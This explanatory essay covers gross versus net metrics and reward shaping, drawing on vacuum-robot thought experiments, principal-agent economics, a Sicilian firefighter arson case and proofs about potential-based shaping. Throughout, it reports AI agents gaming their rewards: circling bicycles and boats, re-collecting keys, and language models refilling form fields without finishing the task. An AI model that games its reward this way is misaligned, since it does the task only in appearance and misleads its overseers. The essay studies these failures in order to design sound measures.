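# Gross versus net metrics and agents that undo their own work

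## What gross and net measures count

A gross measure of work adds up events in one direction, such as dirt collected, tickets closed or bugs fixed. A net measure compares the final state with the starting point or another stated baseline. The two usually rise together, but they diverge when whoever does the work can also undo it, because undone work can be done and counted again. An agent whose pay or score depends on the gross figure may then do better by reversing and repeating its work than by finishing it. The standard example is a vacuum cleaner, but the agent can also be another kind of robot, a language model, a company or an employee.

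### The vacuum cleaner

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, asked how an owner should judge a robot that vacuums a dirty floor. Their main text offered the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible measure. In a footnote, they warned that "you often get what you ask for", and that some clever agent would score well by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. They added that the owner really wants to know how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to find out than the weight of the dirt. People keep using gross measures largely because weighing a bag of dirt gives a number at once, without anyone having to inspect the floor.

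An exercise in the same chapter also uses a gross score. The robot earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses 1 for each action, and loses 1,000 if it is away from home when it switches off. The score does no harm here because none of the robot's five actions (go forward, turn right, turn left, suck and switch off) puts dirt on the floor.

*The Vacuum World*, the Lisp program for this world, computes the score from the pieces of dirt inside the robot. If a programmer had added an action for emptying the bag, the robot would have lost 100 points for each piece it dumped, and sucking the dirt up again would only have regained them. Dirt carried in from the garden would still have raised the score. Dumping dirt and bringing it in are therefore separate tricks, and a measure can block one without blocking the other.

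A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* moved the warning into the main text. In this version, the robot cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor, cleans it up again, and so on, so it needs no outside supply of dirt. Russell and Norvig suggest awarding one point for each clean square at each time step instead, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Their general rule is to design measures "according to what one actually wants in the environment" rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. The passage remains in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, next to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning to be sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one we really desire. That edition calls the general danger the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for.

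Others have retold the story since. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues noted that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), the robot punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. This version is harder to detect, because the robot only cleans after the puncture, and anyone who started watching then would see a hard-working robot with a leaking bag. These are all thought experiments, so they show that the incentive can exist but not how often real agents act on it.

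### The terms

A savings account can illustrate the basic terms. The balance is a *stock*, the quantity that the work should change. The sum of all deposits in a year is a *gross measure*, because it doesn't subtract withdrawals. The change in the balance between 1 January and 31 December is a *net measure*, and the balance on 1 January is its *baseline*. The baseline is a choice. If the account earns interest, the saver could instead use the balance that would have built up without any deposits or withdrawals that year, so that interest on the old money doesn't count as saving. A *cycle* is a sequence of actions that returns the world to an earlier state. If the saver takes out €100 on Monday and pays it back on Tuesday, total deposits rise by €100 but the balance ends up where it started.

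In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, an *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. At each time step, it observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a number called a *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. For example, "If this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square" is a complete policy for a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

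That sum usually gives less weight to later rewards. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each further step, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps later adds only about 0.35 to the total. This matters for cycles because most of their earnings lie in the future. One point now and another at every second step, forever, comes to about 5.3 points at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. An agent that cleans its square once and leaves it clean gets 1. (The cycle also has costs, and it pays only if a lap earns more than it takes.)

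A small example shows how the measures differ. A robot stands on one of two dirty squares. It has an action that the textbook's version lacks, called Dump, which puts dirt back on the square under it. The shift lasts twelve steps. A plain cleaner sucks, moves to the other square, sucks again and then does nothing. A recycler alternates Suck and Dump until it has cleaned its starting square five times, then moves to the other square, cleans it and does nothing for the final step.

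| Measure | Plain cleaner | Recycler |
|---|---|---|
| Squares cleaned (gross) | 2 | 6 |
| Clean squares at the end, minus clean squares at the start (net) | 2 | 2 |
| Clean squares at each step, added up over the shift | 22 | 10 |

The recycler beats the other robot three to one on the gross measure. The two tie on the net measure, so an owner who wanted to discourage recycling would have to add something, such as a small penalty for each action. Only Russell and Norvig's remedy, which measures how clean the floor is at every step, ranks the recycler lower, because its floor was dirty for much of the shift.

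They point out that their remedy can't always distinguish a robot that does a mediocre job all the time from one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks, because both can reach the same average cleanliness. They leave the choice between them to "the diligent reader".

### Three reasons for doing a thing twice

Someone can do, undo and redo work without it being a trick. *Self-created work* exists only because the agent that earns from it caused the need for it, and the recycler's last four cleanings of its starting square are a pure case. *Accidental rework* comes from mistakes, such as when a plumber fits a joint badly and has to come back. *Useful undoing* is removing something as part of doing the job well. For example, a programmer writes 400 lines to find out whether an idea works, throws them out, and writes 150 that stay. The gross count is 550 lines and the stock at the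 end is 150, although the programmer hasn't cheated or made a mistake.

Counting events does not distinguish gaming from ordinary rework, because the difference lies in why the work was undone. A fair test is to ask what would happen if redoing the work paid nothing. The recycler would stop dumping, but the plumber would still fit some joints badly and the programmer would still discard the prototype. Running this test requires changing the pay or finding similar workers who are paid differently. A log of events is rarely enough to establish the reason, so a high rate of rework is weak evidence of gaming.

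Accidents and self-created work are also harder to separate than the plumber example suggests. An exercise in *Intelligent Agents* describes a "Murphy's law" vacuum world in which, a quarter of the time, the Suck action fails to clean a dirty square or deposits dirt on a clean one. Suppose a robot in this world gets a point for each square it cleans and keeps pressing Suck on the same square. It needs four presses on average to make the square dirty and one and a third to clean it again, so it gets a point about every 5.3 presses. The square only gets dirty when the Suck action malfunctions, but if training has settled on this policy because it scores points, the work is still self-created.

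Such a robot need not represent a plan to make dirt, so for a learning system "deliberate" can only mean that the behaviour persists because of the reward. The word can keep its ordinary meaning for employees and companies.

### An accurate count that misleads

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, gives it in connection with examination results. McIntyre (2000) traces the idea to Charles Goodhart, once Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes Goodhart's own version, which was about statistical regularities that tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control.

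The law covers several kinds of failure, and Amodei and colleagues illustrate two of them with a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, which makes the reading false. If it is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The reading is then accurate, but it measures bleach use, which only happened to go along with cleaning.

The recycler fits neither description. It really did clean a dirty square six times, and an auditor who checked every entry would find nothing wrong. The count misleads because it omits the opposite events. Write C for the number of cleanings and D for the number of times a clean square became dirty. The net change is then

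N = C − D.

Let C be the dirt a cleaning robot collects, D the dirt added to the floor, and N the net amount removed, C − D. If D comes only from other people's muddy shoes and is the same for every robot, ranking robots by C also ranks them by N. But if a robot controls D, it can raise C and D together throughout its shift without changing N. A better dirt sensor doesn't solve this problem. The owner has to count D as well or inspect the floor.

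It is debatable which known form of Goodhart's law this fits. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the proxy differs somewhat from the goal. In the extremal form, their relationship changes at extreme values. In the causal form, the two are linked, but not by cause and effect, so changing one may not change the other. In the adversarial form, people game the proxy. For a learning robot, the extremal form seems closest, since dirt collected tracks cleanliness well enough as long as nobody dumps any. An employee who breaks things to bill for the repair looks more like the adversarial form.

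Recent theory bears on how bad the divergence can get. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the earlier assumption that the goal is statistically independent of the discrepancy between goal and metric. They found that when both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. With a heavy-tailed discrepancy, they constructed an example in which over-optimisation occurs. In the notation above, the discrepancy is D, which the robot chooses, limited only by the length of the shift. Their theorems do not deal with robot vacuums specifically, but I would be slow to assume that D is light-tailed for an agent that can dump at will.

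### Undoing to escape a charge

An agent can also undo its work for the opposite reason, to avoid a penalty for having changed things. Amodei and colleagues sketched such a penalty to prevent side effects like broken vases. The designer subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state. Amodei and colleagues called this version very naive because the agent would also resist changes caused by nature or other people.

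Suppose the robot earns its point for cleaning and then receives a penalty at every later step for how much the floor differs from its state that morning. If the penalties add up to more than the effort of emptying the bag, the robot does best to put the dirt back, which is called offsetting. When it opens the bag, it looks just like the recycler. The recycler then cleans again to earn more points, while the penalized robot can leave the dirt where it is because the floor matches the baseline again and the penalty has stopped. A designer who confused the two could make matters worse, because a penalty measured from the dirty morning floor, added to stop a recycler, would give it a second reason to dump the dirt.

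## When creating work pays

The recycling robot has a reason to dump its dirt only if the reward for the next cleaning is greater than what it loses by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The same condition applies to anyone rewarded per item, and simple arithmetic is enough to check when it is met.

### Gains, losses and net change

Let Φ (phi) stand for the stock, such as the number of clean squares. At each step the stock rises, falls or stays where it is. The *gross gain* G is the sum of all the rises, and the *gross loss* L is the sum of all the falls, written as a positive number. Cleanings minus dirtyings is then one case of a general rule:

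N = Φ(end) − Φ(start) = G − L.

If a floor goes from 3 clean squares to 5, down to 4 and then up to 7, the gross gain G is 5, the loss L is 1 and the net gain N is 4.

Most stocks have a limit. A floor of ten squares can't have eleven clean ones, and a program can't have fewer than zero bugs. Let M be the largest net change that is possible from the starting point. Since G = N + L and N can't exceed M,

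L ≥ G − M.

While the floor is still dirty, an agent can raise G without any losses. Once the floor is clean and N has reached its limit, each further point of G requires a point of L. That loss can come from the agent dirtying the floor itself or from other people's muddy shoes.

An owner can use this to check a cleaner's report without watching the shift. If the cleaner reports 55 cleanings on a floor of ten squares, squares must have become dirty at least 45 times during the shift.

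How often someone measures the stock also matters. A manager who counts open tickets once a month sees only the net change between counts. If an employee creates a problem on the 3rd and solves it on the 5th, neither event affects the monthly count of open tickets, but the tally of closed tickets still rises by one.

### The price of a cycle

Suppose an agent earns w for each fix. To get one extra fix out of a world that needs none, it has to make some damage, at cost d, and repair it, at cost r. With probability q someone catches it, and it then pays a penalty F, which costs it qF on average. The cycle pays if

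w > d + r + qF.

The last term comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. If the offence brings in Y, and the offender faces a punishment worth f with probability p, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into utility. For someone indifferent to risk, utility can be measured as money, so this becomes Y − pf. Replacing Y with w − d − r and requiring a positive result gives the condition for a profitable cycle, w − d − r − pf > 0.

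Agents are tempted to create their own work mainly when they have spare time. As in Becker's comparison with other uses of time, d and r have to include whatever the agent could have earned in the same hours. A robot on a floor full of real dirt gets one point per step by cleaning it. If dirtying a square takes one step and cleaning it takes another, alternating between the two earns only half a point per step, so the robot has no reason to start until the real dirt runs out.

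Even with a long backlog, an agent can gain by creating work if the real jobs are hard. It can choose damage it knows how to repair, just as a programmer who plants a bug knows which line to change. If a real bug takes a day to fix, a planted one takes ten minutes, and both earn the same bonus, the programmer can earn more by planting bugs than by fixing real ones.

Damage takes little effort when a match or a deleted line is enough to cause it, and so does repair when the agent has kept a copy of what it destroyed. The agent is unlikely to be caught when the same damage also happens by itself, because nobody can attribute a particular case to the agent. In theory, a heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught. If a cycle of damage and repair clears €30 and the risk is one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed €3,000 to deter it. In practice, an employer can rarely take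 much more than the job and the pay. Becker notes that people with judicial experience tend to think certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment does. In his model this is true only of offenders who like risk, while those indifferent to risk respond to the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment.

The payer controls w, but can't set it at will, since it also has to make honest work worthwhile. If a real repair costs R, the safe payments are those for which

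R ≤ w < r + d + qF.

When real and self-made damage cost the same to repair, the safe range of payments per fix is d + qF wide. If causing damage is free and untraceable, the range is empty, and any payment high enough to motivate an honest agent will also reward a dishonest one. The range is also empty when real damage is much harder to repair than planted damage. None of these terms includes harm to other people, so a cycle of damage and repair can profit the agent even if it burns down a field.

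This seems to have happened in Sicily. In August 2017 the Italian state police announced the arrest of the leader of a squad of 15 volunteer firefighters at Santa Croce Camerina. The volunteers received an allowance for call-outs but nothing for waiting at the station. Police said that during shifts the leader drove off and set fire to bins or land, usually with fireworks. He then returned to the station and waited for a call from the emergency control room, which always sent the nearest crew. *Sicily fire crew 'caused fires for cash'* (2017), a BBC report, put the pay at about €10 an hour, so w was low, but so was the cost of a firework and a short drive. Because the pay was hourly, larger fires, which took longer to put out, also paid more.

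False alarms were even easier. Police said that squad members and their relatives and friends phoned in reports of stray animals. After such a call, the crew did not have to explain why they had used no water, and nobody could check the report because the animal might have wandered off.

Any single call was hard to disprove, but the total prompted an inquiry. The squad went out 120 times for every 40 call-outs by another squad, and some of the other volunteers wanted to join it. A small risk of detection on each call adds up over many calls. If each call independently had a 1% chance of detection, 80 surplus calls would carry about a 55% chance of at least one detection. Firmer evidence than the count came from phone records, wiretaps and satellite trackers. Polizia di Stato's *Ragusa*, a shorter statement on the case, reports that the trackers placed the leader's car at the sites of fires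 minutes before the calls. Police said that almost all of the volunteers confessed under questioning.

### Ten squares and a hundred steps

The choice of measure can remove the gain from creating work, without anyone having to catch the agent doing it. Suppose a floor has ten dirty squares and a shift lasts 100 steps. Cleaning or dirtying a square takes one step, and moving takes no time. An honest agent cleans the ten squares and rests for the remaining 90 steps, while a cycling agent cleans them and then uses the 90 steps to dirty a square and clean it again 45 times.

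The cycling agent does 10 + 45 = 55 cleanings, the most any agent can do. Cleanings plus dirtyings can't exceed 100, and cleanings minus dirtyings can't exceed 10, so twice the number of cleanings can't exceed 110.

Russell and Norvig's alternative awards one point per clean square per step. Over the first ten steps, both agents collect 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points. The honest agent then has ten clean squares for 90 steps, which adds 900 points. The cycling agent's floor alternates between nine and ten clean squares over those steps, which adds 45 × 9 + 45 × 10 = 855.

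| Measure | Honest agent | Cycling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Squares cleaned (gross) | 10 | 55 |
| Squares cleaned, minus 0.01 per action | 9.9 | 54 |
| Net change in clean squares | 10 | 10 |
| Net change, minus 0.01 per action | 9.9 | 9 |
| One point per clean square per step | 955 | 910 |

As on the two-square floor, net change removes the reward for cycling but doesn't penalize it, so a habit left over from training or a small side benefit could still lead the agent to cycle. A penalty for each action can make cycling score worse than not cycling. Any penalty above zero is enough on the net measure, but on the gross count it has to exceed half a point, because the cycling agent gets 45 extra points for 90 extra actions. This is the profit condition again, with a reward of one point and the same penalty for damage and repair.

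Penalizing every action can discourage useful ones. *Intelligent Agents* describes a robot that keeps moving back and forth after everything is clean, and does badly if it loses a point for each move. A better robot would stop. But if squares can become dirty again, it should check them occasionally, and a large enough penalty would outweigh the benefit of checking.

The cycling agent loses only 45 of 955 points on the score for clean squares over time, because it repairs its damage at once. If it had instead alternately cleaned and dirtied one square for the first 90 steps and then cleaned the whole floor in the last ten, its gross count would still be 55 and its net change 10, but it would score only 100 for clean squares over time. The loss depends on how long the damage lasts, so this score penalizes very quick cycles only slightly.

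Adding a bonus for each cleaning to this score can bring the problem back. With a bonus of b, the honest agent gets 955 + 10b and the cycling agent gets 910 + 55b, so the cycling agent scores higher whenever b is greater than 1. An owner who already rewards clean floors and adds a bonus "for effort" could easily set b above 1.

### Other ways to raise the count

The cycling robot does real damage and real repairs. A gross count can also climb without them.

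An agent can get credit for the same item more than once. If a support worker closes a ticket without solving the problem, the customer reopens it and the worker closes it again, which counts as two closures. In many video games, a collected item reappears after a while, so a player can collect it repeatedly by standing still and waiting. Giving each item a permanent identity and rewarding it only once prevents this, but an agent that can create new items can get around the rule.

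An agent can inflate its count of completed work without damaging anything by splitting one item into many. For example, a programmer can file one fault as five reports and close all five. A net count of open reports corrects for this only if the baseline was set before the split. The number of open reports then falls from one to zero, a net reduction of one, whereas with a baseline set after the split it falls from five to zero, a net reduction of five. Weighting items by size works better than relying on a net count.

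The choice of unit can also lead people to merge items. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes an insurance company whose employees lost their whole annual raise if they were absent or late three times within six months. Because the company counted absences, not days, a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one. A worker close to the limit had an incentive to stay out sick during the second absence until the first was more than six months old.

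Finally, an agent can let preventable damage happen. A caretaker who ignores a dripping pipe may later earn a fee for replacing the ceiling. Ignoring the pipe also saves the effort of fixing it, and it is hard to prove that anyone neglected it on purpose. Kerr's example is an American rule that gave employees who reported a fraud up to 30% of the amount, with no stated limit on the payment. Because their share grew with the fraud, they had reason to delay the report or even help the fraud along. Kerr doesn't report how often anyone did so, and the example is best read as an argument about the incentive.

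The Sicilian crew's stray animals are a different case, because the recorded events never took place. Better checking of records would catch such false entries.

### Distorted measures in economics

Economists study these problems as *principal-agent* problems, in which a principal pays an agent to act on the principal's behalf. Kerr's article, first published in 1975, mostly collects cases in which organisations reward one thing while hoping for another. In Broward County, Florida, for example, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging the same person competent. Of 598 cases begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Without the rate under a flat fee, we can't tell how many of those findings the higher fee caused. Perhaps most people who reached a hearing really were incapacitated. Kerr argues more convincingly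 that such schemes persist because managers like simple numbers and some parts of a job are much easier to see than others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model agents who divide their attention between several tasks. In one version, a homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot, and the job is worthless without care. The contractor will do some work without extra pay and doesn't mind how it is split between the two. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to stop taking care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the contractor. If they are only partial substitutes, the best bonus may be smaller but not zero.

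Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples concern neglect. Factory workers on piece rates, for instance, may let quality slip or wear out shared machines. A recycler goes further and spends effort making things worse. One of their footnotes discusses a closer case, in which an agent can manipulate the performance measure but wastes some resources doing so. The best incentive then balances that waste against the extra genuine work it induces, which means lowering w.

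Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to remedies that don't change the bonus. A principal can restrict what the agent is allowed to do, which for a vacuum cleaner would mean leaving out the Dump action. Or the agent can own the asset. They observe that fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. They attribute this to franchisees bearing any loss in the value of their own restaurants, such as the cost of repairing a fryer they break.

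*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally fails to produce the best possible incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. It also shows that how well such a contract does depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective. An owner can misjudge that relationship, as the ten-square floor shows. For the first ten steps, each cleaning adds one to the count and one clean square to the floor. An owner who set the bonus based on those steps would think the measure was perfect, and would then pay for 45 further cleanings that left the floor no cleaner.

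## Reinforcement learning agents paid for progress and not charged for retreat

People who train reinforcement learning agents often add bonuses for progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never reach it by chance. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* earns a reward about once every half a million steps. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) traces the term "reward shaping" to experimental psychology. B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement towards it.

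A bonus for steps forward is a gross measure unless steps back carry a penalty. Several agents have learned to collect such bonuses without finishing the task.

### Circles, touches and reappearing keys

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the program received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). If the goal is far away, a lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer, which earns a reward, and then takes it about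 100 metres back without a penalty.

In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) tells the bicycle story with a bonus for balancing instead. That would be a different mistake, since a bicycle can balance without getting any closer to the goal.

Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle moving along four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 100. A bonus of 3 for moving toward the goal makes a forward move worth 2 points, while a move back still loses 1. The bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting it scores highest by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal.

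The discount factor γ determines whether finishing is the best policy. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and riding straight to the goal about 103, so finishing is better. With γ = 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 points and riding straight to the goal about 106, so finishing is no longer the best policy.

Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the bicycle problem on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. They gave one agent an extra point for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, this agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had discovered a cycle of moves that earned extra points. An agent that was just slow to learn would have improved. A similar bonus did less harm when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, because the aim there is to keep going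 as long as possible.

A soccer robot received extra reward for getting the ball, since a player needs the ball to score. Parr says the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Unlike the bicycle, it has hardly any progress to undo. It only has to break contact for a moment, so it is mostly being rewarded repeatedly for the same possession.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but are not directly rewarded for progressing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets. The game put the targets back each time, so the agent didn't have to undo anything to score again. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way,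 but scored on average 20% more than human players.

An agent that Salimans and Chen trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge* is a weaker case. They started it near the end of a single recorded game and moved the starting point back as it learned. It eventually scored 74,500, against 71,500 in the recording. At one point, enough time had passed for a key to reappear, and the agent used it to take a different route. Salimans and Chen attribute the higher score to extra diamonds, not to the key, though the key also seems to have been counted twice, since the first key in the game earns a reward. They describe its reappearance as a feature of the game they hadn't known about, while OpenAI, in its notes on the published code, calls it "a flaw in the emulator" that the agent learned to exploit. There was only one training run, which lasted two weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the agent had learned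 to wait for the key or just happened to be there.

In a more recent case, the agent does undo its own work. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent had simulated needs to explore, grasp things and open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent earned a reward whenever its total need fell. Some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp.

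This cycle earned the agents less than going to the goal would have. Metoyer checked nine of them on 200 layouts, with needs growing at the fastest rate in the experiments. Their average discounted return, counting both the task reward and the relief of needs, was −0.94, because the other two needs kept growing while the agents played with the key. Every layout had a route to the goal worth at least 0.97. A cycle in an agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reward favours it, because the training may have got stuck.

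Language models can learn similar behavior. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training them, warns that a model rewarded for each form field it fills in will learn to fill in fields repeatedly without completing the task.

### Charging for the way back

Stuart Russell, one of the authors of the vacuum cleaner textbook, helped to find a general repair. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add bonuses without changing which behaviour is best, as long as the bonuses follow a certain formula. Each state s has a value Φ(s), its *potential*, such as the number of clean squares or minus the distance to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the designer adds

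F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares Φ to a landscape. The agent earns points for going uphill and pays for coming down.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

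The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens to every later potential. After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Since the agent can't change where it started, the bonuses shift every policy's total by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

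In Klassen's example, which has no discounting (γ = 1), the four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before there was a bonus.

Wiewiora writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from this kind of shaping, though a single cycle can appear to when γ is below 1 and potentials are negative. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, with γ = 0.99. A bicycle that stands still ten metres away receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points at every step. Over an endless run, these bonuses total 10 points after discounting. A bicycle that rides to the goal and stays there collects the same total sooner, so standing still brings no net benefit.

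Ng and colleagues also showed that the formula is necessary, in the sense that any other added bonus may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless.)

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the bonuses around a loop add up to more than zero, there could be a task in which going round the loop loses slightly less reward than the bonuses add, so they make a loop worthwhile that wasn't before. If the bonuses add up to less than zero, they could deter the agent from a loop that was worthwhile. Only bonuses that cancel around every loop are safe in every environment.

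If the bonuses around every loop sum to zero, each bonus is the difference between the potentials of two states. To find the potentials, set one state's potential to zero and give every other state the sum of the bonuses along any route to it from that state. All routes to a state give the same sum, because each must cancel against the same return route.

In a particular task, other bonuses may be harmless too. Going forward and back in Klassen's example loses 2 points, so the cycle still loses points with any bonus below 2 for a forward move. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. Using their result requires knowing how actions change the state, and designers often turn to reinforcement learning because they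 don't know this.

### Paying for the change itself

A designer could also leave out γ and pay the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is a net measure paid in instalments. Parr mentions that people sometimes skip the discount in practice, and it looks like a detail when γ is 0.99. But leaving it out adds a new goal, as a rearrangement shows:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is the potential-based bonus, which always adds up to −Φ(s₀). The discounted sum of the plain changes is therefore

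−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

An agent rewarded for improving the state is in effect rewarded for holding a good state, by (1 − γ)Φ per step. If Φ is the number of clean squares, this is a scaled-down version of Russell and Norvig's remedy for the vacuum cleaner.

The floor with ten dirty squares shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose the shift never ends, γ = 0.99, and we add an idle robot to the honest and cycling ones.

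| Reward | Idle | Honest | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per cleaning | 0 | 9.6 | 54.6 |
| Plain change in clean squares | 0 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Potential-based bonus alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, the honest and cycling robots tied on net change. With discounting, the cycling robot falls behind because each time it loses a point for the dirt one step before it earns the point back.

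The bottom row of the table shows why shaping can guide an agent but can't define its task. When shaping is the only reward, the honest robot gains between 0.9 and 0.99 points for each cleaning, then loses 0.1 points at every step while the floor stays clean. These losses eventually cancel its gains, leaving it with the same total as if it had never cleaned.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That explains why the boat circled, but the game score also contained no separate reward for finishing the race. If OpenAI had turned the target points into potential-based bonuses and changed nothing else, the agent would have had no incentive to circle or to race, so it would also have needed a reward for crossing the finish line.

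In Q-learning, a program keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that a program with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry. The two programs also choose actions in the same way under almost all the usual rules. Shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with a guess about which states are promising, and experience can overwrite that guess.

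The ideal first guess would be the true value of each state, the reward the best policy can still expect from there. Klassen points out that using it as Φ makes learning easy. However, the same function can be disastrous as a task reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state, loses 1 point passing through an intermediate state, and then reaches a goal that earns it points and returns it to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. The best policy then earns about 0.97 points per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. An agent that receives these values as its reward earns the most by staying in the intermediate state, where it collects about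 97 points per step while the designer loses 1.

A sufficiently patient agent rewarded for the plain change in value would do the same, because it is in effect rewarded for staying in a high-value state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, mixing even a little value into the reward is enough to cause this behavior if the goal is worth a lot and the agent can't return to it often. They also discuss Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on rewards learned from people. One stayed at the top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and another moved left and right in *Private Eye*.

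Still, rewarding the plain change in Φ limits how much reward an agent can get from a cycle. In Metoyer's reward, for example, Φ is minus the agent's total need. The agents started each episode with a total need of 0.75, and Metoyer used the same cancellation to prove that no policy can get more than 0.75 in reward from relieving needs, however often it drops the key.

### When the repair fails

The proof for potential-based bonuses assumes that the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can happen if an episode stops while this term is still large. The agent can end at a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or at one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero with γ = 0.99, it gets 990 points for the worthless goal and 109.9 for the good one. The bonus makes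 the worthless goal more attractive whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in. The last step then cancels what the agent gained by climbing, and in the example the goals are worth 0 and 100 again. Cancelling only the last bonus isn't enough, because the same difference in potential could arise one step earlier. Time limits matter too, because they can end an episode in any state. Without this remedy, if the ten-square shift stopped after 100 steps with a clean floor, the leftover term would be worth about 3.7 points. The owner might welcome that, but it would reward net change rather than just guide the agent.

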